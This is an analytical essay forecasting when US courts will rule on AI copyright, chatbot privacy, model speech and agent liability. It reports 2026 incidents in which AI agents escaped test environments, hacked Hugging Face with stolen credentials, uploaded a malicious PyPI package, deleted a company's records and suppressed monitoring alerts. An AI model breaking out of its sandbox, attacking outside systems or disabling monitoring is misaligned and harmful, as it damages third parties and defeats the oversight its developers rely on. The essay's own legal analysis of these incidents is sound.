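Between 2005 and 2022, people without lawyers filed about 23,000 new federal lawsuits a year. They filed 41,490 in 2025 and another 29,323 in 2026 by May, according to eDiscovery Today's *Spike in Pro Se Filings* (2026). *Access to Justice in the Age of AI* (Shah and Levy, 2026) found that the share of federal civil cases brought without a lawyer, excluding suits by prisoners, had been steady at about 11% but reached 16.8% in fiscal year 2025. *The New Pro Se*, a separate study of about 2.8 million filings, found almost the same increase.

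AI is probably responsible for much of this growth. The growth is mostly in types of case that require formulaic documents, which chatbots write easily, and Shah and Levy did not find growth in more complex types. Research cited in ArentFox Schiff's *AI-Powered Pro Se Litigation Is Flooding Federal Courts* found signs of AI writing in more than 18% of complaints by people without lawyers in 2026, up from almost none in 2019.

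The law firm also quotes Patrick Schiltz, the chief federal trial judge in Minnesota, who called the surge "an existential threat to the federal courts". The figures so far are less alarming. ABA Journal's *With support from AI, more pro se cases hit court dockets* puts federal civil suits at about 300,000 a year, so the extra suits in 2025 added roughly 6%. AI Directory's *AI Tools Driving More Self Represented Court Cases* (2026) reports that Shah and Levy found more paperwork in each case but no evidence that cases took longer. Some data suggest that judges dismiss AI-drafted suits earlier than others, which would limit the burden (MLex's *AI Drives Spike In Pro Se Filings But Not Courtroom Success*).

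The burden could still grow, and it would reach the appeals courts later than the trial courts. Judges and clerks may recover some of the time by using AI to search records and summarize briefs. To allow for a heavier burden, the author adds up to a year to the estimates that fall in the 2030s, but nothing to the estimate for AI training, since those cases are already well advanced.

### Four estimates

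The table gives the range of years in which the Supreme Court is likely to first rule on each question. The author estimates that there is about a one in ten chance of a ruling before each range begins.

| Question | Practice became common | Middle of the search-law range | Author's central estimate | Author's range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is training AI on copyrighted work fair use? | 2022 | 2033 | 2030 | 2028–2036 |
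| Does the Fourth Amendment protect chatbot conversations? | 2025 | 2036 | 2036 | 2031–2050 |
| Is a model's output protected speech? | 2022 | 2033 | 2031 | 2028–2040 |
| When is a developer liable for an agent's acts? | 2025 | 2036 | 2040 | 2031–never |

**AI training.** *Thomson Reuters v. Ross* offers the fastest route to a Supreme Court ruling on AI training. The Third Circuit refused to rehear the case on December 2, 2026, so Ross has until early March 2027 to petition the Supreme Court, unless it gets an extension. In Thaler's case, the justices asked the government for a response on November 26, 2025 and declined to hear the case a little over three months later, according to the docket on SCOTUSblog. On a similar schedule, they would decide by June or October 2027 whether to hear Ross's case and could rule by the middle of 2028. To stress the case's importance, Ross told the Third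 Circuit that a finding of fair use in AI training was "paramount" to national security, according to Bloomberg Law's *Ross Invokes Anthropic National Security Clash in Fair Use Case* (2026).

The author gives the justices only about a one-in-five chance of taking the case. Ross is out of business and its product did not generate text, so a ruling might leave the larger dispute unresolved. A ruling on a generative model that competes with the works it was trained on without reproducing them would settle that dispute. Several cases could produce one, but they keep getting delayed. Judge Eumi Lee had planned to hear fair use arguments in the music publishers' case on July 15, 2026 (ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Summary judgment trial gets pushed back in Concord Music v. Anthropic* (2026)). She was still hearing them on October 30, when she called Anthropic's position "slippery" and complained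 that she could not get clear answers about the model's outputs (Law360's *'I Can't Get An Answer'*). In the case against Meta, thirteen authors have asked Judge Vince Chhabria for permission to appeal early to the Ninth Circuit (Law360's *Meta AI Order Offers Novel Question For 9th Circ., Authors Say*).

If one of these judges rules in the first half of 2027, an appeal would take until 2028 or later, and the losing side would petition the Supreme Court around the start of 2029. The justices would then hear the case in the term that begins in October 2029 and rule by June 2030.

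The clearest test for chatbots would be a case in which investigators obtained a suspect's conversations without a warrant. Such a case may be slow to arise because investigators have been getting warrants and OpenAI asks for them. A second test would be a warrant to identify everyone who typed a certain phrase into a chatbot. If police first do either in a contested case in 2028 or 2029, and a ruling takes seven more years, it would come in about 2036.

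The upper end of the range is late because the lower courts may agree with one another. In *Chatrie* the Supreme Court reasoned that people do not give up their privacy merely by using the ordinary services on their phones. If every appeals court extends that reasoning to chatbots, users will be protected without a Supreme Court ruling, and the justices will have little reason to take a case. Of the four questions, this is the only one where a long delay might do little harm.

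**Speech.** A suit over a death or an injury, like Megan Garcia's, is a slow way to find out whether a chatbot's words are speech, because the parties can settle before a court decides. A challenge to a state law restricting what chatbots may tell people would be faster, because companies can sue before the law takes effect and the state has no commercial reason to settle. Florida and Texas passed laws in 2021 limiting how social media companies moderate posts, and the Supreme Court ruled on both in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), though it sent the cases back to the lower courts. The author therefore expects a ruling about two years earlier than search law would suggest. That ruling would settle the question only if the justices said whether the First Amendment protects the output itself, and not just the users who read it or the people who write a chatbot's instructions.

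**Agents.** Liability for accidents is mostly a matter of state law, over which each state's highest court has final authority. The U.S. Supreme Court could take a case only if it involved a federal issue, such as a developer's claim that the First Amendment or a federal statute protected it. The nearest precedent is Section 230, the 1996 law that shields websites from liability for what their users post. The Court did not hear a case about the law's scope until *Gonzalez v. Google* in 2023, 27 years later, and it decided that case without interpreting the law. The author's central estimate for a ruling is 2040, with about one chance in four that the justices never rule.

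In practice, consistent decisions by the highest courts of a few large states, or an act of Congress, would settle most of this. The first state decisions could easily come by the early 2030s. But a company that deploys an agent in all fifty states would then have to follow several different rules.

### What others have forecast

In *Tracking The Slow Movement Of AI Copyright Cases*, Davies and Naydonov (2024), two lawyers at White & Case, reported that people in the technology industry expected the Supreme Court to resolve AI copyright questions within a few years, while lawyers expected it to take much longer. Davies and Naydonov agreed with the lawyers and predicted a resolution in 2033. They based this on the smartphone patent suits, most of which ended by 2018, about 11 years after Apple launched the iPhone.

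Counting from ChatGPT's release, the middle of the search-law range is also 2033. This is mildly reassuring because the two methods use different cases. But Davies and Naydonov were forecasting when most of the litigation would end. One smartphone patent case reached the Supreme Court in 2016, about nine years after the iPhone's launch. The same interval after ChatGPT's release gives 2031 or 2032, close to the author's 2030. Davies and Naydonov were too pessimistic about the trial courts. They saw no reason to think that any of the newer suits would move faster than *Ross*, but Judge William Alsup ruled on fair use only ten months after authors sued Anthropic.

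Lawyers who spoke to Tech Brew (2025) expected the courts to take years, with the Supreme Court likely to decide many of the questions. In February 2026, the law firm Morrison Foerster correctly wrote in *AI Trends for 2026 Copyright Litigation* that the year was unlikely to bring final answers. It saw judges converging on the view that training a general-purpose model is highly transformative, but disagreeing sharply about other issues. Appeals courts are therefore more likely to split over whether AI products damage the market for the originals than over whether training is transformative, and that split could lead the Supreme Court to take up the question.

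Traders on the prediction market Kalshi were more optimistic, putting the chance that the Supreme Court would agree to hear an AI copyright case before 2027 at 26% on March 25, 2026, according to PredictMarketCap's *Will the Supreme Court hear a case about AI and copyright law* (2026). This looks too high even without hindsight. The justices had declined to hear Thaler's case three weeks earlier, and the Third Circuit had not yet ruled in *Ross*. For the Court to take a case in time, an appeals court would have had to rule, a party would have had to petition, and the justices would have had to grant the petition, all within nine months. With less than a month left, Ross has not yet filed its petition.

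### The delay and the pace of AI

In 2019, the year a man robbed the credit union in *Chatrie*, OpenAI introduced GPT-2, a language model that could write a few plausible paragraphs before becoming incoherent. By the time the Supreme Court ruled in the case in 2026, federal agents had served a warrant on OpenAI to identify a suspect from what he had typed into ChatGPT.

One way to express this gap is to count how often some measure of AI doubles while a case is in the courts:

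doublings = 12 × years ÷ months per doubling

In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) measured how efficiently AI models use computing power when they choose experiments on eight open-ended AI research tasks, and found that this efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025. The author's central estimate is that a ruling on AI training is about three and a half years away. At that rate, efficiency would double 14 times (12 × 3.5 ÷ 3) before the ruling, an increase of more than 16,000-fold. It would double 38 times before a ruling on chatbot conversations, which is estimated to be nine and a half years away.

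These numbers are not a forecast of what AI will be able to do. The trend covers less than a year, or three to four doublings, and the formula assumes it will continue at the same rate for many times that long. The trend also covers only one skill. A model that needs half the computing power to choose a good experiment is not twice as capable in general, or twice as dangerous. The result also depends heavily on the doubling time. A measure that doubled every seven months would double only six times by mid-2030, a 64-fold increase.

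The formula does show how dated the evidence in a case may become. The facts in the suits over training concern models from the early and middle 2020s, and an appeals court generally has to work from the facts the trial court recorded. An opinion in 2030 would therefore describe systems most people had stopped using. In Stanford CIS's *The Supreme Court Is Stubbornly Analog*, the law professor Ryan Calo worries about the same lag in surveillance cases. He thinks if courts are slow to respond, police may have to be doing "Orwellian things" before a judge stops them.

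### When courts have moved in days

Courts can move much faster than any of these estimates. On June 15, 1971, the government sued the *New York Times* to stop it from publishing the Pentagon Papers. It sued the *Washington Post* three days later, according to Rudenstine, a law professor who wrote a history of the case. The Supreme Court agreed to hear the *Times*'s appeal and excused the parties from printing their briefs. It heard the case on Saturday, June 26, and ruled for the newspapers on June 30, fifteen days after the first suit, according to the record of *New York Times Co. v. United States* (1971).

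Some justices thought this was reckless. John Marshall Harlan, who had written the privacy test in *Katz*, complained in dissent that the Court had been "almost irresponsibly feverish". Chief Justice Warren Burger wanted a setting that allowed "thoughtful, reflective deliberation".

The TikTok case was almost as quick. In 2024 Congress passed a law that would ban the video app in the United States from January 19, 2025 unless its Chinese owner, ByteDance, sold it. TikTok and its users argued that this violated the First Amendment. The law set up a compressed process for such challenges (Goldman 2025, in *Supreme Court Upholds TikTok Ban, and Domestic and Foreign Censors Rejoice*), which started in a federal appeals court instead of a trial court. The appeals court upheld the law in December. The challengers went to the Supreme Court on December 16. The justices took the case two days later,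 heard argument on January 10 and upheld the law on January 17, according to Wiggin and Dana's *Supreme Court Update*.

In *TikTok Inc. v. Garland* (2025), the Supreme Court kept its analysis narrow because the technology was new and it had little time to decide. It quoted Justice Felix Frankfurter, who wrote in a 1944 case about taxing airplanes that judges facing new problems should take care not to "embarrass the future". The Court assumed, without deciding, that the First Amendment applied to such a law, and upheld the law. A fast ruling on AI would probably leave the general question open in the same way.

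In 2026 Judge Harold Kahn took only about a week to order OpenAI to keep an alleged stalker's ChatGPT account locked.

Courts could act quickly in these cases for similar reasons. Someone faced harm that money could not repair later, and that harm was either already under way or expected on a known date. The facts needed little investigation, since nobody disputed what the newspapers planned to print or what the TikTok law said. The judges could also issue a short order allowing or forbidding something, without working out rules for a whole industry.

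Suits over AI training have none of these features, because a company can pay for the copying afterwards. A case about a law banning a particular model from a fixed date would have all of them, as would a case about an agent that was still damaging someone's computer systems when the victim reached a judge. The author puts the chance that an American court will issue an emergency order restricting a deployed AI agent by the end of 2030 at about 90%. The central estimate for a Supreme Court ruling on who is liable for what agents do is ten years later. But people can't ask a judge to stop a danger they don't know about. None of the people whose call records the NSA collected could have gone to court in the seven years before Edward Snowden leaked the agency's order, and a company that uses its most advanced AI only internally could leave outsiders in the same position.

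## How courts may go wrong over advanced AI

Search law went wrong in several recurring ways, and courts could repeat each of them with AI. Some are errors in a ruling, such as a poor analogy, while others keep a dispute from reaching a judge. The probabilities in this section are the author's estimates.

### Treating an agent as something older

In *Olmstead* the justices applied a rule made for houses and papers to a telephone wire. Judges could likewise fit an AI agent into one of several older categories, and their choice would largely determine who is liable for the damage it causes. If they treat it as a tool, whoever used it is responsible. If they treat it as an employee, the company that runs it is generally liable for wrongs it commits on the job, even ones the company forbade. If they treat it as a publisher, the company may claim protection under the First Amendment or a statute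 like Section 230.

The Ninth Circuit treated an AI assistant as a tool in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI* (2026). Perplexity's web browser has an assistant that shops on a user's instructions. The assistant sends pictures of the screen to Perplexity's servers, which send back directions for moving around the site. Amazon told Perplexity to keep the assistant out of its store and sued in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal hacking law. The Act punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer without authorization. Judge Milan Smith wrote that the assistant is "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes", and concluded that the customer using it, rather than Perplexity, had accessed Amazon's computers.

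This makes sense when a customer asks an agent for toilet paper and the agent buys it. But suppose a customer asks for the cheapest flight, and the agent guesses an airline employee's password to get a staff discount. The customer never meant to break in, and a judge could reason that the developer never entered the airline's computers. Nobody would then be liable under the hacking law, even though the developer built a program that guesses passwords. Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit* (2026) notes that the law requires a person to have done the accessing, and that the hard part is identifying that person.

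A judge can avoid the gap by asking who controlled the agent and who could have prevented the act. The Ninth Circuit left room for this by not deciding whether Perplexity might control the assistant closely enough on other facts, or whether someone could sue the company for negligence or another civil wrong. But later judges may quote the phrase about tools and leave out the limits around it.

### Rules that stay while the facts change

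Government lawyers used *Smith*, a 1979 ruling about the numbers one man dialed, to defend collecting the whole country's call records. Han (2020), in *Constitutional Rights and Technological Change*, calls this problem "doctrinal obsolescence", in which judges keep applying a framework that no longer fits the world. He thinks constitutional law is prone to it because people expect rights to stay the same, but judges write the rules for the technology and habits of their time.

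With AI, this could easily happen to the law on cameras in public places, where police have mostly won. A trial judge who thinks that software able to search the footage calls for a different ruling may still have to follow an appeals court's decision about older cameras. Some judges have already warned about AI, which makes this error easier to correct than it was after *Smith*, but their warnings won't protect anyone until a court acts on them.

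*Kyllo*'s "general public use" condition can protect people less as more people buy a device, even if police use it in the same way. Suppose a phone app could work out from tiny vibrations in a window what people inside a house are saying, and ten million people installed it. A judge who read the condition literally would let police use the app without a warrant. Courts have already counted the popularity of night-vision goggles and iPhones in the police's favor.

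Negligence law has a similar weakness, because judges measure carelessness partly by what others in the same business do. Anthropic described running models without their cybersecurity safeguards as standard in tests of hacking skill. When California sued OpenAI over a break-in by its agents, a spokesperson replied that every major AI lab had identified the same challenge, according to Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*. If common practice alone set the standard, labs would owe outsiders less care as more labs took the same risk.

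Judges will probably avoid that mistake. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a federal appeals court held tugboat owners responsible for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings, even though most tug owners did not supply radios. Negligence also depends on what a developer could foresee, and every publicized break-in makes the next one easier to foresee.

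### Rulings that are too narrow, too late or too early

In *Carpenter* the justices declined to say whether police need a warrant for less than seven days of location records, and officers waited eight years for an answer. The Ninth Circuit's ruling on Perplexity is narrower still. It interprets the word "access" in two hacking laws for one product and one website, and applies to the technology "only as presented in the filings". A court in New York could decide that Perplexity did enter the site through the same browser, because the company's servers direct the assistant. Perplexity would then have to follow different rules on each coast. Such conflicts give the Supreme Court a reason to step in, but they are expensive for a company whose product works the same way everywhere.

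*Chatrie* concerned a Google service that had changed by the time the justices ruled, and courts will almost certainly rule on AI models that nobody uses any more. A judge might decide in the 2030s, for example, whether Anthropic tested Claude Mythos 5 carefully. Anthropic's study of break-ins by its Claude models already compared those models with newer ones. In a simulated copy of one incident, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while two later models were willing about 30% of the time.

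A ruling about an AI system that goes out of use does little harm if the rule concerns what the system did and to whom. The holding in *Chatrie* outlived Google's service because it covered phone location records in general.

Courts can also rule too early, on a wrong picture of the technology, as Kerr thinks the justices did in *Olmstead*. Amazon's suit is a clearer example. In March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney granted an injunction against the assistant in a short order that treated its access to customers' accounts as Perplexity's own. The Ninth Circuit suspended the injunction while it considered the case, then vacated it in August after finding that Perplexity's servers never communicated directly with Amazon's. In *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, McCarthy (2026) recalled calling the March decision "a shockingly poor effort". Because a court has already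 issued one early order against a deployed agent, the 90% estimate above for such an order by 2030 applies to one that stays in force.

Developers can misunderstand their own systems too. On July 30, 2026, Anthropic reported that its incidents were closer to operational failures, and that Claude had apparently attacked real targets because it believed they were part of a simulation. After more analysis, it concluded that the models had been biased toward that belief despite considerable evidence against it. It also said it should not have made such strong claims based only on what Claude had written about its own beliefs. A judge ruling in August on the best account available might have attributed the break-ins to an honest mistake.

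### Disputes that never reach a judge

Since *Davis*, defendants have had little reason to challenge a new police method, because courts usually admit the evidence anyway. Victims of AI agents may also find that suing is not worth the trouble. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face chose not to sue, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review.

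Even a victim who sues may be unable to change what the developer does. Gray's *Reconsidering Two US Constitutional Doctrines* recounts the case of Adolph Lyons, whom Los Angeles police choked unconscious during a traffic stop. In 1983 the Supreme Court refused to let him seek an order changing the department's chokehold practices, because he could not show a real and immediate threat that officers would choke him again. A company that escaped AI agents have hacked would have similar trouble in federal court, since it can rarely show that such agents will hack it again.

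State officials can get around this by suing in their own courts under state law. Two weeks after OpenAI disclosed the attack, a coalition of states sent the company a letter (Iowa Attorney General, 2026). California sued on November 16, asking for an order to stop the harm, the profits OpenAI made from the challenged practices, and fines of $2,500 per violation. OpenAI had told the state that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times in testing, according to *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* (Stanciuc, 2026). If a judge counted each incident as one violation, the fines would come to about $200,000, a trivial sum for OpenAI. Counting every misled customer would produce a much larger sum, but the order to stop the harm would matter more than either amount.

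A company's internal use of its strongest models can be as hard for outsiders to see, and so to challenge, as the NSA's telephone program was. One of the Claude models that broke into outside systems was an internal research model. Boone cites OpenAI's October report that agents it used internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring.

Existing disclosure laws mostly do not cover such events. *Media Monitor* reports that California, New York and Illinois require developers to report only incidents that cause more than 50 deaths or injuries or $1 billion in damage, or that involve deception that materially raises catastrophic risk. OpenAI disclosed two earlier incidents, at a German wiki and at the software repository RubyGems, only after outside researchers had found them. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports that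 the state alleges the company answered its subpoenas with blog posts, other public information and redacted letters. Sometimes developers themselves do not know about an incident. Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 test transcripts, missed an incident from January 2026 that the company found only in August.

Government surveillance of AI users could be just as hard to challenge. If investigators order a chatbot company to hand over a thousand users' conversations and forbid it to tell those users, they won't know to object, and a court may not let the company object for them. Gray cites a 2017 ruling that Microsoft could not assert its customers' Fourth Amendment rights when it challenged such gag orders.

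### How likely each error is

The estimates in the table run to the end of 2035.

| Error | Forecast | Author's estimate | What would show the forecast wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old category | An appeals court calls an agent a tool and excuses its developer from an act no user asked for | 50% | Courts decide such cases by who controlled the agent or could have prevented the act |
| Outdated rule | Most appeals courts that decide the question let police run AI searches of camera networks without a warrant | 60% | Most of them require a warrant, or the Supreme Court does |
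| Test that weakens | An appeals court approves police use of an AI tool partly because the public can buy it | 70% | Courts disregard sales, as Alaska's did, or the justices drop the condition |
| Ruling too narrow | Appeals courts disagree for five years about who answers for an agent's acts | 65% | Courts converge, or Congress sets one rule |
| Withdrawn system | The first Supreme Court decision about a particular AI model concerns one its maker has already replaced | 95% | The justices hear an urgent case about a current model |
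| Ruling too early | An appeals court's mistaken account of how an AI system works controls other cases for five years | 30% | Such a mistake occurs and nobody corrects it |
| Weak remedies | No victim of the 2026 break-ins wins a court judgment against a developer | 85% | A victim wins damages or an order |
| Hidden practices | A serious incident inside an AI company stays secret for more than a year | 80% | Audits or whistleblowers turn up only incidents that companies had already reported |

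The estimate for early errors is low because appeals courts can correct them, as the Ninth Circuit did within five months. Nobody can appeal a practice that never reaches a court, so weak remedies and secrecy are more likely to do lasting harm.

### Agents that broke out of their tests

The 2026 break-ins show how several of these errors could arise in one dispute. OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills in an environment it believed was isolated. The models found a previously unknown flaw in a service there, moved from machine to machine inside OpenAI's research network and reached one with internet access, according to KQED. They concluded that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test and broke in, partly with stolen credentials. Hundreds of agents took part over about two and a half days. OpenAI learned of the attack days later from Hugging Face.

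Anthropic's incidents began differently, with a configuration mistake. An outside partner had built all the tests, and Claude was told that it had no internet access, but the mistake had left the connection open. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed three incidents after Anthropic reviewed its own tests, and the company later added the fourth. In one test, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public library from which most Python software comes. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database. In another, Claude Opus 4.7 recognized that its target was a real company but treated it as part of the exercise because the company shared a name with the fictional target. The model downloaded user data and deleted records.

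#### What a prosecutor would have to prove

If a person had done these things, a prosecutor would have a strong case under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. As printed in the U.S. Code (2014), the Act covers anyone who intentionally accesses a protected computer without authorization and either recklessly causes damage or, even without being reckless, causes both damage and loss. A separate offense covers sending a program or command, but it requires intentional damage. Carelessness about whether an agent might get out is therefore not enough for any of these offenses.

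Nobody at OpenAI or Anthropic told the models to enter these companies' systems. *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026) quotes the Justice Department's policy, under which prosecutors must be ready to prove that the defendant knew at the time the facts that made the access unauthorized. The OpenAI engineers who ran the test did not know the access was happening.

The law professor Paul Ohm suggested one way around this to a Senate committee, saying that reports on the incident would read like a confession if "AI agent" were replaced with "OpenAI employee". The comparison conveys how serious the conduct was, but it assumes what a prosecutor would have to prove. A company can be guilty through an employee because the employee is a person whose intention the law can attribute to the company. Under the Ninth Circuit's reasoning, an AI agent is not a person and cannot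 be the one who accessed a computer.

Treating the agent as a tool does not necessarily help the developer, though. A customer directed Perplexity's assistant, but in a safety test the developer or its contractor gives the instructions, so the developer is the nearest thing to a user. The prosecutor's only difficulty would then be proving intent.

Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer whom Johnson interviewed, thinks repeated escapes could supply it. The first company whose agents escaped could plausibly say it did not know escape was possible, but later companies could not. This argument is too broad, because knowing that something may happen differs from knowing that it is happening. Anthropic now knows that Mythos 5 took harmful actions in about 80% of simulated runs of one test. The argument would be much stronger against a developer that had such a figure, ran that test again and knowingly left the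 internet connected. A jury could reasonably conclude that the developer had accepted a break-in as nearly certain.

A jury convicted Robert Morris over a program that disabled parts of the internet in 1988. People who expect charges often cite his case, but Morris had an intention that is missing here, because he released his program so that it would enter other people's computers. Only the scale of the damage was an accident.

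Prosecutors also seem reluctant. FBI Director Kash Patel suggested to Congress that the bureau would focus on people who create models to commit crimes, according to *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability* (Tucker, 2026). Nobody had filed criminal charges by mid-October, according to *AI Agents Hacking Escapes CFAA Charges Due to 1986 Law* (Mills, 2026). The author puts the chance that either company will be convicted of hacking over the 2026 incidents at about 2%.

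A court that stretched the Act to cover them would make a different mistake. Judges read ambiguous criminal statutes in the defendant's favor, partly so that people can know in advance what is illegal. The Ninth Circuit worried that Amazon's reading could turn customers into accomplices to hacking merely for using a shopping assistant.

#### California's laws

On September 29, the nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI in San Francisco, arguing that "OpenAI is responsible for the conduct of its agents" (Lotz, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*, 2026). The suit relied on California's hacking law, which also covers a person who knowingly causes access without permission. OpenAI called the suit "completely without merit" (Bot Mutiny, *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach*, 2026).

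The nonprofit also cited section 1714.46 of the California Civil Code, in force since January 2026, which bars a company that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in its defense that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". The section removes that defense, but a plaintiff must still prove everything the hacking law requires, including that OpenAI acted knowingly. To show this, the complaint alleges that OpenAI knew its agents were out of control, according to Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*. The section's reference to harm "to the plaintiff" is also a problem for the nonprofit, because the agents broke into Hugging Face instead.

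#### What a negligence plaintiff would have to prove

Negligence fits the facts much better, because a plaintiff does not have to show that anyone intended the break-in. The plaintiff must show that the developer owed them a duty of care, failed to take reasonable precautions against a foreseeable kind of harm, and so caused them a loss that the law compensates.

Cutting the test environments off from the internet, as intended, was a fairly easy precaution, and Anthropic believes it would have prevented its incidents. OpenAI's failure to notice a two-and-a-half-day attack would also be hard to defend.

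Foreseeability would be the main dispute. OpenAI called its models' behavior "unexpected" and "unprecedented". California calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*) and alleges that OpenAI ignored signs that agents had escaped in the preceding weeks. A plaintiff usually has to show only that the general kind of harm was foreseeable, not the exact way it happened. OpenAI's agents had already hijacked the German wiki and RubyGems in May, so its position was weak by July, at least if its staff knew about those hijackings.

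Anthropic's January incident came before all of these, which helps the company. But Anthropic had already described milder forms of the same recklessness in reports on earlier models, including a model that searched for users' credentials. The UK AI Security Institute would face a harder question over a separate incident because, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), it had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access while the model ran without safeguards.

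Jack Nelson, a security executive whom Tucker interviewed, compared a developer to someone who keeps a tiger and does not lock its cage. Courts have traditionally held owners of wild animals liable even if they were careful, so a judge who took the comparison seriously would not require proof of negligence. The developer would have to pay even if its AI escaped through a flaw nobody could have found. That would be harsh, but the developer is still better placed than Hugging Face to prevent an escape or insure against one.

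A victim could prove carelessness and still lose, because courts often refuse to compensate purely financial losses in negligence cases, and copying a database does not damage it. The company whose records Claude deleted would have a stronger claim than one whose records it only read. Anthropic could also blame the partner that built the faulty tests, because section 1714.46 still allows evidence of other people's fault. The author expects most of these claims to settle, including California's, with about a 75% chance that the state's suit ends in an agreement rather than a contested judgment. If so, a trial judge's early rulings may be the only guidance other developers get. *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that Anthropic itself considers liability for autonomous AI an open question.

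### Waiting, legislating or ruling provisionally

Delay may spare courts some of these errors. Both the first Perplexity order and Anthropic's first explanation of its incidents were out of date within months, which fits Kerr's advice to wait. But the mistake in the Perplexity order did little harm because the order was temporary and the company could appeal it at once. The errors in *Olmstead* and *Smith* came in final rulings that only the Supreme Court could undo.

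Legislatures may also act first. More than six months before the attack on Hugging Face, California barred defendants from using an AI's autonomy as a defense. Mills reports that Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy have introduced a bill to extend the federal hacking law to "AI agent operators". Gray doubts that Congress will lead, because it has tended to follow the courts on new technology, as it did when it passed a wiretap law after *Katz*. Early legislation can also favor developers. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told lawmakers that AI labs were asking for an exemption from liability, which he opposed. Section 230 is a precedent for such an exemption, and if Congress passed one, most of the questions in the previous pages would never reach a judge.

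Han proposes a middle course. He thinks that judges normally have good reasons to prefer clear rules, but that in periods of rapid change those rules fit the world too badly to be worth keeping. In his view, judges should then openly reconsider what a right is for and write narrower, more flexible rulings that they expect to revise. His model is *Carpenter*. Such a ruling becomes a step toward a new framework if the technology turns out to require one, and otherwise remains a limited exception to the old rule.

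*Carpenter* did work this way, since the justices built the broader rule in *Chatrie* on it. But an open-ended rule makes the good-faith exception easier to use, because an officer is hardly culpable for misreading a standard that judges deliberately left vague. Han's proposal would therefore protect defendants only if courts also changed the remedy, or if judges ruled on new methods when police applied for the warrant.

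Han's approach suits negligence law better. Jurors always ask whether the developer took reasonable care, given the precautions and warnings that exist at the time, so courts don't have to overrule a precedent when models improve. His approach suits criminal law worst, because people need to know beforehand what will send them to prison. The Ninth Circuit's opinion on Perplexity is modest in the way Han wants, since the judges tied it to the technology before them. But it includes little of the reflection on basic purposes that he also asks for, so it gives the next judge few reasons to extend or limit it.

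### What a late ruling can repair

A late ruling can still compensate people for harm that can be measured in money. If a court rules in 2030 that training on copyrighted books was unlawful, it can order payment for each book, although by then an author may have lost readers and the company may have closed, as Ross did. A hacked company can change its passwords, rebuild its servers and claim the cost from the developer.

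Other harm can be only partly repaired. In some of OpenAI's incidents, agents reached employee records with names, birth dates and addresses. A court can order the company to delete its copies, but nobody can take back what a third party has seen, and people cannot change their birth dates. Releasing a wrongly convicted defendant does not restore the years he spent in prison.

Courts cannot undo some harms, such as a teenager's death. If an agent copied a powerful model onto computers abroad, that might also be impossible to undo, because a judge could forbid the model's use but could not find every copy. No one has disclosed such a theft, but California alleges that agents once gained administrator access to the system that stores OpenAI's passwords and keys, which is the kind of access the theft would require.

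Courts already have a test for separating these cases. To get a preliminary injunction in federal court, a party must generally show that it is likely to win, that it is likely to suffer irreparable harm without the order, that the balance of hardships favors it and that the order serves the public interest. The test worked well in Amazon's case. The company feared that customers would have a worse time shopping and pointed to security risks that its own expert could not fully reproduce, so waiting for a full trial would do it little harm.

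Preliminary injunctions work badly for harms that are improbable but enormous. Suppose a hospital network could prove that a developer's next test had a one-in-fifty chance of disabling its systems. The harm would be irreparable, since patients might die, but it would not be likely. The Ninth Circuit lets a strong showing of hardship make up for some doubt about who will win the case, but the plaintiff must still show that irreparable harm is likely. A judge who followed that rule would have to let the developer proceed. A legislature could require the developer to disconnect the test from the internet first.
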